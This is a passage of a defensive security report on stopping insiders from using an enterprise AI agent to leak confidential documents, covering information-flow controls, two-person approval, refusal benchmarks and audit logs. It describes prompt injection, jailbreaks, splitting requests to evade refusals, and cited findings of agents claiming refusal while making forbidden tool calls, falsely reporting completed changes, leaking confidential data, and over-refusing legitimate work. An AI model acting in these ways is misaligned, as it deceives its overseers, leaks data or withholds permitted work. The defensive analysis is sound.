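The easiest way to avoid blocks is to have the agent read less. Zhou and Zhang argue that limiting an agent's permissions should begin with its choice of plan, because two plans can do the same job with very different access. To find a customer's delivery date, for example, the agent could look up the order number in the order system instead of searching every document for the customer's name. They also point out that sending documents to an outside analysis service discloses them, so a plan that does the analysis locally may avoid a block.

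When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the task's, FIDES can store it under a placeholder and give the main model only the placeholder's name. The model can pass the placeholder to another tool, or have a separate, isolated model extract something from the stored material. The result takes only the labels of the documents used in that step. If the agent can tell from the titles which document is the delivery schedule, it can have the date extracted from that document alone, and the message to the customer stays labeled general. If it has to put all 30 documents through the isolated model, the result is still labeled confidential.

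The isolated model can also give very short answers, such as yes or no, which the company can exempt from the restrictions because each one reveals so little. This is reasonable when the danger is a malicious web page. But an insider writes the questions and can collect many answers, so the company would have to limit how many can leave under this exemption.

Costa and colleagues also mention methods that estimate which inputs influenced an answer and apply only those inputs' labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a related idea, in which each output's label records how much information the output contains about each source. Both would let the delivery message through, but they replace a deterministic rule with an estimate, and an insider can keep trying different requests until the estimate is wrong.

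The last remedy is to have a person approve individual blocked messages. Prudentia does this instead of letting the agent ask for a document's confidentiality label to be lowered, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation. To protect against insiders, the approver can't be the person who made the request.

### What the tests measured

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which Muruaga also used, with its 97 ordinary tasks and its attacks hidden in the material that the agent reads. Without any rules, 152 attacks succeeded against a simple agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o. With the rules switched on, none did. This table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that the agents completed when nobody was attacking:

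| Setting | Simple agent, no rules | Simple agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The rules stop a simple agent from completing many tasks. FIDES recovers much of that loss, except in travel, but the remaining loss is still large. Better models reduce the loss. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's o1, both of which are now old models.

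These percentages are a poor guide to how many tasks would fail at the example firm under a confidentiality rule. Many of the failures came from rules against acting on untrusted material. Several banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which such rules are supposed to prevent. A company worried only about insiders could leave those rules out, though it would then need another defence against prompt injection.

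Prudentia tells the model which rules apply, so that it can plan actions the rules allow. With OpenAI's o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of the AgentDojo tasks without asking a person for anything, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. With o4-mini, and with people able to approve blocked actions, the two completed similar shares of the tasks, but Prudentia needed about 19 approvals and FIDES about 37. Needing fewer approvals matters more if a colleague, rather than the user, has to give them.

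On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and only 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. Shi and colleagues had the system accept every proposed expansion of the list, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the lists, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

The tradeoff is small because Progent checks the name and details of each tool call but doesn't track where the data came from. If the firm's rules permit mail to a supplier, Progent will let the agent send that supplier the acquisition papers. The AgentDojo test also included no company rules that forbade anything, so it didn't measure how well such rules work.

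All three teams tested hidden instructions and assumed, as is usual, that the user is honest. Their results show that the software reliably enforces its rules. None of the tests examined whether the rules would stop an insider, which depends on who wrote them and whether they bind the user.

### Rules learned from normal use

AgentGuardian, which Abaev and colleagues built, learns its rules instead of having people write them. It records an agent's work during a trial period and derives patterns for acceptable inputs, the usual order of tool calls, and limits such as normal working hours. Afterwards it reports or stops any activity that doesn't fit those patterns.

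Abaev and colleagues tried it on a research assistant that emails its summaries and on an IT support agent. For each agent, the system learned from 60 normal runs and was then tested on 40 more normal runs and 10 bad ones. In total, it caught 18 of the 20 bad runs and wrongly stopped 8 of the 80 normal ones. At that rate, the example firm would wrongly stop 4,000 tasks a day, although a longer trial period would probably reduce that.

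Of these systems, AgentGuardian had the test closest to a malicious user, because the bad inputs were in the request itself. Some asked the IT agent to run unrelated system commands. But the two bad email addresses in the published examples are malformed, with a doubled or missing @ sign, so mail to them would never arrive. The normal examples include an ordinary Gmail address. The test therefore doesn't show whether AgentGuardian would stop email to a thief's working address.

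Learned rules are also weak against insiders because the method assumes that nobody misuses the agent during the trial period. An outsider who already has an account could teach the system that their address is normal. A deal team member also normally reads acquisition papers and then writes to outside lawyers, which is the same order of actions as the theft. Learned patterns are useful as a first draft of a recipient list, which someone at the company should then review.

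### What no rule on sending can reach

Computer scientists have known the limits of this approach for half a century. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson asked how to stop a program that runs on private data from passing the data to anyone other than the party that started it. Lampson listed ways the program could leak data, including files, messages and the bill it sends for its services. The hardest to close were those Lampson called covert channels, which aren't designed for communication, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is.

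FIDES leaves some of these routes open. Costa and colleagues note that somebody who can watch the order of an agent's tool calls may infer a little about the data, and that their guarantee doesn't cover timing or the size of network traffic. A thief who wants 12 documents has little use for routes that leak so little. The exception for the caller in Lampson's definition matters more. An insider using the agent is the caller, so even under perfect confinement the agent could display the acquisition papers on the thief's screen.

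The firm can also restrict which screens show the agent's answers. FIDES normally checks only tool calls and lets answers to the user pass, but Costa and colleagues note that a company can check the answers too. The firm could show confidential answers only on computers that it manages, which would stop an outsider who has stolen a session and opened it on their own machine. It wouldn't stop an employee at a managed computer from photographing the screen with a phone. Some companies discourage this by printing the user's name faintly across confidential pages, but if an outsider controls the analyst's computer, the photograph will show her name instead of the outsider's.

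Anyone who has read the planned price can also remember it, since it is a single number, and repeat it in conversation. The only way to reduce that risk is to keep the price from people who don't need it.

Finally, the recipient may be an accomplice. If the firm has approved 300 outside domains with 50 mailboxes each, the agent can write to 15,000 addresses, and a thief needs control of only one. Labels that name individual readers narrow the possible recipients to the two outside lawyers. If one of them is in on the theft, or has lost control of a mailbox, the message will pass every check, because the rule permits sending those papers to that lawyer.

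## Deciding which actions need approval, and by whom

Rules about recipients can't cover every case. The deal team may need to send the draft agreement to a new outside accountant who isn't on any list yet, and an outsider using a team member's account could make a request that looks the same. Someone has to judge whether the recipient should get the documents. Most agents ask the person who made the request, so an insider stealing documents would be asked to approve the theft.

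### Why asking the user doesn't help

Approval prompts, like most defences against prompt injection, rely on the user being honest. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 systems that let users control what an agent may do. Nearly all of those that named an adversary focused on the agent misbehaving because of a mistake or hidden instructions. Only one covered malicious users. The firm should keep approval prompts to catch mistakes and some prompt injection, but shouldn't count them as protection against insiders.

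An agent may act without asking for approval. When Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, ChatGPT's ordinary chat asked before every action that a permission setting covered. Its agent mode, which works through a remote browser, had no such settings and opened Gmail without asking. Claude, set to "Needs approval", approved the creation of an email draft without asking the user.

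Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in an October update that an automated check would replace approval prompts by default in most Claude apps on several plans. Enterprise administrators get an email before the change reaches them.

### Two keys held by two people

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a principle called separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people can hold the keys, and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. The paper's examples are a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only when two people give the correct command.

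Businesses usually call this separation of duties. Swift, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions, includes it in its security rules. Under the 2022 rules, according to a copy published by SECURITM, the same person may not both submit and approve a transaction. Swift has since updated the rules. Deloitte reports that the 2026 version has 26 mandatory controls and that every Swift user must confirm each year that it complies with them.

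A theft from Choice Escrow, a property-closing company in Missouri, shows what can happen when a payment doesn't need a second person's approval. An employee fell for a phishing message that installed malware. According to American Banker's *Appeals Court*, the thief obtained the employee's user name and password, along with the computer's internet address and other characteristics. The thief then wired $440,000 to an account in Cyprus.

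The bank had offered a setting that required two employees to approve every transfer, but the company had declined it (Krebs on Security, 2013). The setting would have held the order in a queue until a second employee signed in and approved it. The court held that the company had taken on more of the responsibility by declining, and an appeals court agreed that the bank was not liable.

Software developers already apply the principle to AI agents. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that when a project requires approval for changes and a developer has the Copilot agent write one, the developer's own approval doesn't count, so another person has to approve it. The example firm can use the same rule for documents, so that whoever gives the agent a task can't approve what it sends.

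### Choosing the second person

Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service, can hold messages for approval. Microsoft's *Use mail flow rules for message approval scenarios in Exchange Online* shows how to hold a person's mail to outside recipients until their manager approves it, or to require two approvers in turn. If nobody approves a message in time, it isn't delivered. The time limit is two days, but the service processes expired messages only every seven days, so a message can wait up to nine days.

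The mail service applies the rule, so the rule also covers messages that people write by hand. It does not cover links created in the file store, which need their own approval step.

A manager is the easiest approver to set up but may know nothing about the acquisition. The folder's owner can better judge whether an accountant should receive the draft agreement. The firm could name the deal team's leader as approver, with a deputy to cover absences and approve the leader's own messages.

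The approver should sign in with a separate account on a separate device, because malware that controls the analyst's laptop could also control an approval given there. The Payments Association makes this point about phones and laptops. It also describes a Hong Kong case in which criminals impersonated a chief executive on a video call and persuaded an employee to wire money. An approver who doubts a request should therefore call the requester on a number they already have instead of replying to the message.

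Suppose each of the six deal team accounts has a 1% chance of being hijacked in a year, independently of the others. If one account is enough to send the papers, the chance of a theft is:

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 5.9%

If a thief needs two accounts, one to ask and one to approve, the chance of theft falls to about 0.15%, a fortieth of what it is when one account is enough. The real improvement will be smaller, mostly because an honest person can approve a thief's request. If approvers let 24% of bad requests through, the chance of theft is about 1.5%, a quarter of what it is with one account. The improvement is also smaller because hijackings aren't independent. The Binance attackers, for example, used one engineer's computer to reach others.

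The second reviewer could also be another AI system. Since September 2026, companies have been able to count Copilot's approval of a code change towards the required number of approvals, though this is off by default (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, but it can't phone the accountant to check a request. A firm that wants a human check should make sure an AI approval can't replace it.

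### What the approver has to see

Approval prompts differ a lot in how much they show. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that some products' prompts give no context for the action, so people have to guess whether to allow it. Others show the raw command, which technical users can judge but most other people can't.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much this matters. They had 80 volunteers decide on 12 requests each, half of them harmful, using one of four screens:

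| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact action, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The same, plus the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

The last screen stated the combined effect in one sentence, for example, that raw invoice rows had gone into an attachment that was about to leave the company. Only 20 people used each screen, so its advantage over the full log could be due to chance, but its advantage over the short description is large.

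The harmful requests in this study often looked innocent because the recipient was approved and the file had an ordinary name, even though an earlier step had put forbidden data in it. In the example firm, a file called "notes" might contain the planned price. The approver therefore needs to know which documents the agent drew on, and the labels used in information-flow control can provide that.

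To guard against insiders, the screen should show the approver the company's own rule for the folder, for instance that only the six team members and two outside lawyers may read it. This should replace the user's original instructions, which Hossain and colleagues put first on the screen. Their design makes sense if the user is honest, but when the user is the thief, the instructions are part of the attack.

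The approver also shouldn't rely on the agent's description of its actions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic office tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed the deception. An insider doesn't need to compromise the agent, because if the request calls the papers "a brochure for a supplier", the agent's summary may repeat those words. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) advises building approval prompts from the underlying tool calls. Similarly, Exchange's approval notice for mail includes the original message as an attachment, according to Microsoft's *Moderated recipients in Exchange Online*.

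Finally, an approval should apply only to the files and recipients that the approver saw. On GitHub, an approval from Copilot or a human reviewer lapses when somebody adds changes after it. The mail service can enforce the same rule by comparing the message it is about to send with the one that was approved. Without this check, an insider could get approval for a harmless draft and then change the attachment.

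### How many approvals the firm can afford

The firm's agent sends something outside the company in 4,000 of its 40,000 daily tasks. Suppose half of those messages go to recipients the firm has fixed in advance, such as the managers who get a weekly report. That leaves 2,000 messages, or 5% of all tasks. If somebody has to approve each one and takes 30 seconds, the firm spends:

2,000 × 30 s = 60,000 s ≈ 16.7 hours a day

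Approving all 2,000 actions a day would take two full-time employees. If only actions that send confidential material to a new recipient need approval, and these are 1% of the total, there are 20 approvals a day, which take 10 minutes altogether.

The 30 seconds are realistic, since people in Hossain and colleagues' study took about 33 seconds with the best screen. The 1% is a guess. If 120 messages a day go to a new domain and 26% of them carry a confidential label, as in the earlier examples, there would be about 31 approvals a day, which would still take only 16 minutes.

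Interruptions probably take more of approvers' time than the decisions themselves. If each one takes five minutes away from other work, 20 approvals a day take up 100 minutes. The requesters also have to wait. And if approvers refuse about 14% of harmless requests, as people did with the best screen, they will wrongly hold up about three messages a day.

Banks also have to decide which transactions need extra checks. The FFIEC's *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems*, joint guidance from US bank regulators, lists the amount of money, the sensitivity of the information, the likelihood of fraud and whether the transaction can be reversed as factors. Microsoft similarly suggests stricter approval for actions that are harder to undo. For the firm, this means checking emailed files more strictly than shared links, because it can withdraw a link.

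According to Microsoft, Exchange can send a message to an approver if an attachment contains certain words, such as the acquisition's code name. It can also detect attachments that are password-protected or that it can't read. The firm should hold those messages for approval too. Otherwise, a file that Exchange couldn't search would go through just like one that contains none of the words.

### What happens when people approve all day

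People stop reading prompts when they see too many. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably harmless, so the rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers stopped it. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

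Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The company reported this while explaining why it was replacing prompts with the check, and testers in an artificial environment had less to lose than people working on their own projects. But the testers' 5% catch rate is so low that even a large error would not change the conclusion.

The check may not do as well against an insider, because it partly tests whether actions match what the user wants, and a thief wants the documents sent. Anthropic also designed it never to approve sending secrets outside, but a user can switch out of the mode.

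The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study caught 45% of harmful requests even with the worst screen, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. One likely reason is that half of their requests were harmful, so they had reason to look for them. An approver at the example firm is more like Anthropic's testers, because with 20 approvals a day and one attempted theft a year, 4,999 of 5,000 requests are legitimate.

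This is another reason to require approval for fewer actions. If ten people share 2,000 approvals a day, each handles 200, and Anthropic's testers caught almost nothing after 50. Four folder owners sharing 20 a day would handle five each.

People also pay more attention to some kinds of request than others. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests for single actions. An approver may therefore do better with one question about a whole task ("send these 12 files to this address") than with 12 questions about one file each. Asking about the whole task also helps when someone splits a harmful aim into small steps, which Microsoft's red team found can make approval fail.

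Users who get too many approval prompts tend to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had allowed all actions in advance. When an action needs a second person's approval, a company can prevent this by not giving users or approvers an "always allow" button.

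A refusal should also lead to a phone call from the security team, because a thief can try again with another approver. If approvers let 24% of bad requests through, a thief who tries three different approvers has about a 56% chance (1 − 0.76³) of getting at least one request approved.

### Delays, notices and fresh sign-ins

Many messages are too risky to send unchecked but too common for a colleague to approve each one, such as those that send confidential papers to lawyers who have received them before. Companies can use three less burdensome controls for these messages.

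A fresh sign-in makes the user prove their identity again, ideally on a phone, just before the message leaves. It stops an outsider who has stolen the analyst's session, and usually stops one who controls her laptop but not her phone. It doesn't stop a malicious employee, who can sign in as herself. FFIEC warns that attackers can intercept one-time codes and trick help desks into resetting passwords. The phone should show the recipient and the file names, because otherwise the analyst may approve the thief's message, thinking it is her own.

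A delay holds the message for some hours and then sends it unless somebody cancels it. On its own, a delay stops almost no thieves, because they can wait. The analyst might notice and cancel a waiting message that she never wrote, but a malicious employee has no reason to cancel their own. The delay should count only working hours, or a message queued on Friday evening will go out before anyone returns.

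A notice tells a document's owner that somebody is sending the document out. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed a similar idea, in which the computer records when each file was last used and reports this to the owner. They warned that a clever attacker may be able to undo the record, so the notice should come from the mail service or file store, not from the agent. A notice that arrives after the message has gone can reveal the theft but not stop it, though knowing that a colleague will see the notice may deter a malicious employee.

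The delay and the notice work much better together, because the delay gives the owner time to act on the notice. An owner who is notified directly can react in minutes, while a security team would first have to discover the theft.

| Control | Outsider in a hijacked account | Malicious employee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to the user | Doesn't stop | Doesn't stop | A click |
| Fresh sign-in on a phone | Usually stops | Doesn't stop | Seconds per message |
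| Delay only | Stops if the account's holder notices | Doesn't stop | Late messages |
| Notice only | Reveals afterwards | Reveals afterwards, may deter | Owner's attention |
| Delay and notice | Stops if the owner reads it in time | Stops if the owner reads it in time | Late messages and owner's attention |
| Second person's approval | Stops if the approver recognises it | Stops unless the approver is fooled or an accomplice | Waiting and approver's time |

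The document's owner may also be the insider, so notices and approval requests for the owner's own messages have to go to somebody else.

The main difference between a delay and an approval is that, if nobody responds, a delayed message is sent and a message awaiting approval is not. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that systems refuse access by default, because people quickly notice when a system wrongly refuses access but may never notice when it wrongly grants it. The firm should therefore require approval for the acquisition papers, even if a lawyer sometimes gets a document a day late.

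### Who can change the approval rule

An insider who can edit the approval rule doesn't need to persuade an approver. A mail administrator could exempt one address or name an accomplice as the approver, and an outsider who hijacked that administrator's account could do the same. The copy of Swift's 2022 rules also requires companies to separate the permissions that would let someone bypass the two-person check, including those for access control and security settings.

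At the example firm, a second administrator should approve any change to the list of approvers, the conditions that trigger approval, or the exemptions. Such changes are rare, so this adds little work, but the firm needs at least two administrators and a plan for when one of them is away.

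## Whether the model will refuse a malicious employee

Colleagues at the example firm can approve perhaps 20 of the 4,000 messages its agent sends outside each day. It would help if the language model itself refused to carry out a theft through the rest. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so this control comes with the product. But the model has to judge from the request whether it is harmful, and a thief can word a request exactly as an honest colleague would.

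### Why theft looks like ordinary work

Suppose a member of the deal team asks the agent to email the draft purchase agreement to the firm's outside lawyer. The next day, an outsider using the same account asks it to send the same file to a second lawyer who has supposedly just joined the case, but gives an accomplice's address. Both requests use the same words, file and tool. The model can't see who is typing or who owns the mailbox, which are the only differences between the requests.

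The model has only the request, its standing instructions and whatever its tools return to go on. If the user adds that a lawyer needs the file by noon, that claim comes from the same person whose honesty is in doubt. The model can search old mail for the lawyer's address, but a genuine new lawyer's address wouldn't be there either.

A thief can also split the job across several requests so that no single prompt looks openly malicious. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) describes malicious software that gets past refusals this way.

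Refusal training mostly teaches a model to judge whether a request is harmful. But the firm needs to know whether a particular employee may send a particular file to a particular recipient, which depends on facts about the firm that the request may not contain.

### AgentHarm and openly harmful requests

Early tests made it easier for the model to recognize a malicious request by stating the bad purpose outright. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud and cybercrime, expanded to 440 with variations. In one task, the user asks the agent to find a passport forger and order a fake passport. The tools were simulated, and each task needed between two and eight of them. The researchers scored how much of the task the agent completed and, separately, whether it refused.

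GPT-4o mini refused 22% of the requests and Mistral Large 2 only 1.1%. The most cautious model, Llama 3.1 405B, refused 88.3%. The researchers also tried adding an instruction to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak, which is wording designed to make a model ignore its training. The table shows the percentage of requests that three models refused:

| Model | Plain request | With refusal instruction | With jailbreak | With both |
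|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.9 | 82.6 | 13.6 | 89.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2 | 95.1 | 16.7 | 67.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1 | 32.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These models are long out of date, and none of the 11 categories was theft from an employer. Some agents refused only after making several tool calls, so Andriushchenko and colleagues checked every message for a refusal. That timing still matters for documents, because a refusal doesn't protect them once the agent has emailed them out.

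### What current models refuse

Newer models refuse most, but not all, openly harmful tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes a test in which the model was given 112 harmful tasks to carry out on a computer. The tasks covered surveillance and unauthorised data collection, harmful content, and large-scale abuse. The model refused 85.7% of them, and Claude Opus 5 refused 93.8%. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it adds in its products.

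Anthropic also found that the 5.1 model is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. An insider could use this weakness, since they can claim that someone approved almost any theft.

The extra safeguards wouldn't help much here. Anthropic released the next version, Fable 5.2, on November 9. Its strong safeguards cover cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so they wouldn't apply to mailing a company valuation. In early testing they also blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's safeguards did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator thezvi sees "noticeable slippage" in some of the new model's harmlessness scores but isn't worried,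 because most remain very high.

OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that OpenAI can make it refuse more when OpenAI has flagged the user as potentially high risk. This gives the model information from outside the conversation, which it otherwise lacks. It is less useful when an outsider has hijacked the analyst's account, because the analyst has a clean record.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

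A model's answers in chat are a poor guide to what it will do with tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on the same harmful requests, once in plain chat and once with tools available. Between 10% and 52% of the requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call, such as sending data to an unapproved outside recipient. The models were small or fairly old, and the version with tools named the tool to use, which may have encouraged the models to act.

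Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found that larger models sometimes wrote a refusal but made the forbidden tool call anyway. When the standing instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 did this in 211 of the 266 runs in which it wrote a refusal. An employee or auditor who read only the answer would think the agent had not made the call.

A buyer therefore has to judge whether an agent would leak a file by looking at its tool calls, not by asking its model in a chat.

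### Employees who push against policy in a simulated company

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, October 2026) tested 19 models as agents on 41 business tasks, three times each, in a simulated company with ten business systems, including Salesforce, Slack and Jira. A gateway let the agent read everything but blocked and recorded every change it attempted, so the researchers could grade what the agent tried to do. Software flagged suspicious runs, and a person read each one.

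Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 918 (40%) contained a violation. The rates for each model were:

| Range | Models and their violation rates |
|---|---|
| 22–24% | Claude Opus 5.5 (22%), GPT-6 Astra (22%), Nova Pro (23%), Gemini 4 Argon (24%) |
| 29–38% | GPT-6.1 Sol (29%), Claude Opus 5 (37%), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (37%), Claude Fable 5.1 (38%) |
| 41–50% | GPT-6 Sol (41%), Claude Sonnet 5.5 (42%), GPT-6 Luna (43%), Claude Haiku 4.5 (45%), Grok 4.7 (46%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (48%), DeepSeek V3.2 (50%) |
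| 51–55% | GPT-5.6 Sol (51%), Claude Sonnet 5 (51%), GPT-5.6 Luna (53%), Kimi K3 (55%) |

In 290 of the 918 runs, the agent made a false claim, typically that it had updated a record when the gateway had refused the change. In another 266, it believed or obeyed misleading text that the researchers had planted in the company's records. These rates therefore don't measure how often the agent obeys malicious employees.

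Only a few tasks had an employee pressing the agent to do something improper. In one, the user urges the agent to give someone administrative access to the company's cloud account, although there is no record of approval. In another, which is close to document theft, the user wants the agent to post a customer's confidential deal details in a Slack channel shared with a partner. In the purge task, a language model plays a calm, senior-sounding employee who asks the agent, over several messages, to delete records that the retention policy protects.

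The models mostly refused the purge, attempting it in less than a quarter of its 57 runs. Sadon and colleagues counted 13 runs in which an agent acted against a stated policy, almost all of them attempts at the purge, and only five models were responsible. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to start the purge. The published counts don't separate the Slack request from other disclosures.

The purge result is encouraging, but those models had a written policy that plainly forbade the action. They did worse when they had to notice for themselves that a recipient shouldn't see something. When a customer asked about the health of its account, 12 of the 19 models disclosed the company's confidential estimate of how likely that customer was to leave, and seven did so in all three runs. The same weakness would help the thief with the accomplice's address.

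Violation rates also vary widely by kind of work, which overall rates don't show. Claude Opus 5.5 committed violations in 3 of 36 runs on confidential fields and planted documents, but in 12 of 18 on refunds and order support. GPT-6 Astra committed them in 12 of 36 runs on the first kind of work and none of 18 on the second. For a firm worried about documents, the relevant results are those for confidential data, where GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 33 of 36 runs.

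### Checking a claim against the records

One task shows how checking a claim can help a model avoid being misled. A user asks for the status of a support ticket and tells the agent to look in two Slack channels for updates. Messages there claim that staff reopened the ticket, but the ticket system lists it as solved. Sixteen models accepted the Slack claim, in 47 of 57 runs. Opus 5.5 accepted it in none of its three runs, and in one of them it noted that the ticket's history showed no reopening.

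A capable model can therefore catch a false claim when a reliable record contradicts it. An insider can often write to Slack, shared documents and tickets, so the record has to be one that ordinary users can't edit. For the acquisition papers, that could be a protected list of the eight people who may receive them. But once the firm has such a list, ordinary software can check each recipient against it every time. The model's judgement is more useful where no list exists, for example when a user describes a file as a brochure but it contains a valuation.

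### Writing the policy into the agent's instructions

The builder can state the firm's policy in the agent's standing instructions. Cartagena and Teixeira measured how much this helps. They gave six models harmful requests in six fields, including finance and law. Most of the requests used jailbreak techniques. The standing instructions were neutral, contained a reminder about authorisation and personal data, or encouraged the model to use its tools freely. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden tool call:

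| Model | Neutral | Policy reminder | Encouraged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |

The reminder helped every model, and it helped GPT-5.2 by 42 percentage points. It takes an hour to write and can cover rules too vague for software to enforce, such as not discussing a deal outside the team. An honest employee also learns about a rule from it before she breaks it. Even with the reminder, four of the six models attempted a forbidden call in at least 36% of the runs, and Claude did in 5%.

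A builder can unintentionally undo much of the benefit by telling an agent to be proactive with its tools, which made five of the six models less safe. DeepSeek was the exception because it made fewer tool calls of any kind, which Cartagena and Teixeira couldn't explain. The firm should therefore test its wording on the model it uses, and again when the model changes.

The reminder in this experiment told the model to verify that an action was authorised, which a model often has no way to do. The example firm would do better to give the model something it can check, such as the names of the eight people who may receive the acquisition papers, and to say whom to ask about anyone else.

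Even a well-written instruction is weaker than a rule enforced outside the model, because the model weighs the instruction against what the user writes, and an insider can keep writing. An insider with permission to edit the agent can also delete the instruction. Cartagena and Teixeira also tested enforcement, using software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from results. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, but the rate at which personal data appeared in their answers fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model.

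In one of these runs, Claude recognized in its written reasoning that the request was an attempt to manipulate it. It still called a tool to read four sets of production passwords and keys, reasoning that the tool had its own access controls. The software blocked the calls, but if the firm had left the decision to the model, the passwords and keys would have been exposed.

### What refusals cost

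A stricter model also refuses more legitimate requests. Anthropic's September tests of its programming agent included 61 sensitive but permitted requests, such as testing a website for weaknesses. Opus 5 helped with 99.7% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 with 96.9%, but Sonnet 5 refused 90.7% of the malicious requests and Opus 5 refused 83.6%. Anthropic saw a similar trade-off between Sonnet 5 and its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6.

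If the example firm's agent wrongly refused its 4,000 outside messages at the same rates, it would refuse about 12 a day with Opus 5 and 124 with Sonnet 5. The true numbers should be much lower, since Anthropic deliberately chose requests that look suspicious. Sadon and colleagues included legitimate tasks that resemble forbidden ones, and models refused them in only seven runs.

A model can also look cautious because it does little. Nova Pro was among the four models with the fewest violations in the simulated company, but it did its task correctly in only 30 of 122 runs, compared with 88 of 123 for GPT-6 Astra. Much of Claude Sonnet 4.5's good score under neutral instructions came from making no tool call in 74% of runs. A buyer should ask for the share of legitimate work completed as well as the refusal rate.

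Employees who can't get work done with the company's agent may paste the document into another one. The steganographic canaries paper cites data from the security company Cyberhaven, which covers 7 million workers. Cyberhaven classified 34.8% of the data they put into AI tools as sensitive, and 83.8% of companies' AI traffic went to outside tools that it rated as medium risk or worse. These figures show that outside tools are easy to reach, though not that refusals caused anyone to use them. The firm can't enforce its recipient rules or keep records in an unapproved tool. When the agent refuses, it should therefore tell the employee how to get the job done, for instance by asking the deal team's leader to approve the recipient.

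### What a refusal is good for

A model is most likely to refuse when the request is openly malicious, such as when an employee tells the agent to copy confidential files to a private address before leaving for a competitor. Some thieves are this open, and stopping some of them takes the firm little effort. The firm still shouldn't reduce any other control, because the model is much less likely to refuse a thief with a plausible story.

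Refusals also leave a trace. If a model refused six in seven attempts, and each attempt were independent, a thief would be refused six times on average before succeeding. A careful thief would reword the request and be refused fewer times, but even one refusal to send acquisition papers is worth logging, along with the request that led to it.

Some refusals have nothing to do with misuse. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) tests agents on routine requests for company data in which a tool silently returns an empty or garbled result. One fault it looks for is an agent blaming privacy or policy when it received no data. An investigator who saw only the refusal might suspect an innocent employee, so the log should also record each tool call and its result.

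## Logging what agents do and detecting misuse

A thief with a plausible story can deceive the model, and colleagues can check only a small share of what the agent sends out. Some thefts will therefore succeed unless somebody notices them in the agent's records, called the audit log. Software can search the log for signs of a theft in progress, and investigators can use it later to work out who did what.

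### What the audit log should contain

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, gives a minimum list. It includes who started the task, which agent carried it out, each tool action and its destination, the approvals and blocks, and the result. To investigate an insider, the firm needs somewhat more:

| What to record | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
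| The full request and the version of the agent's standing instructions | To tell a user who asked for the theft from a colleague who edited the agent |
| How the task started (typed, scheduled, from a link, from a phone) | To find tasks that a hijacker left running |
| The user, the agent and the session | To connect several small requests |
| The device and network address | To find out whether somebody else was using the analyst's account |
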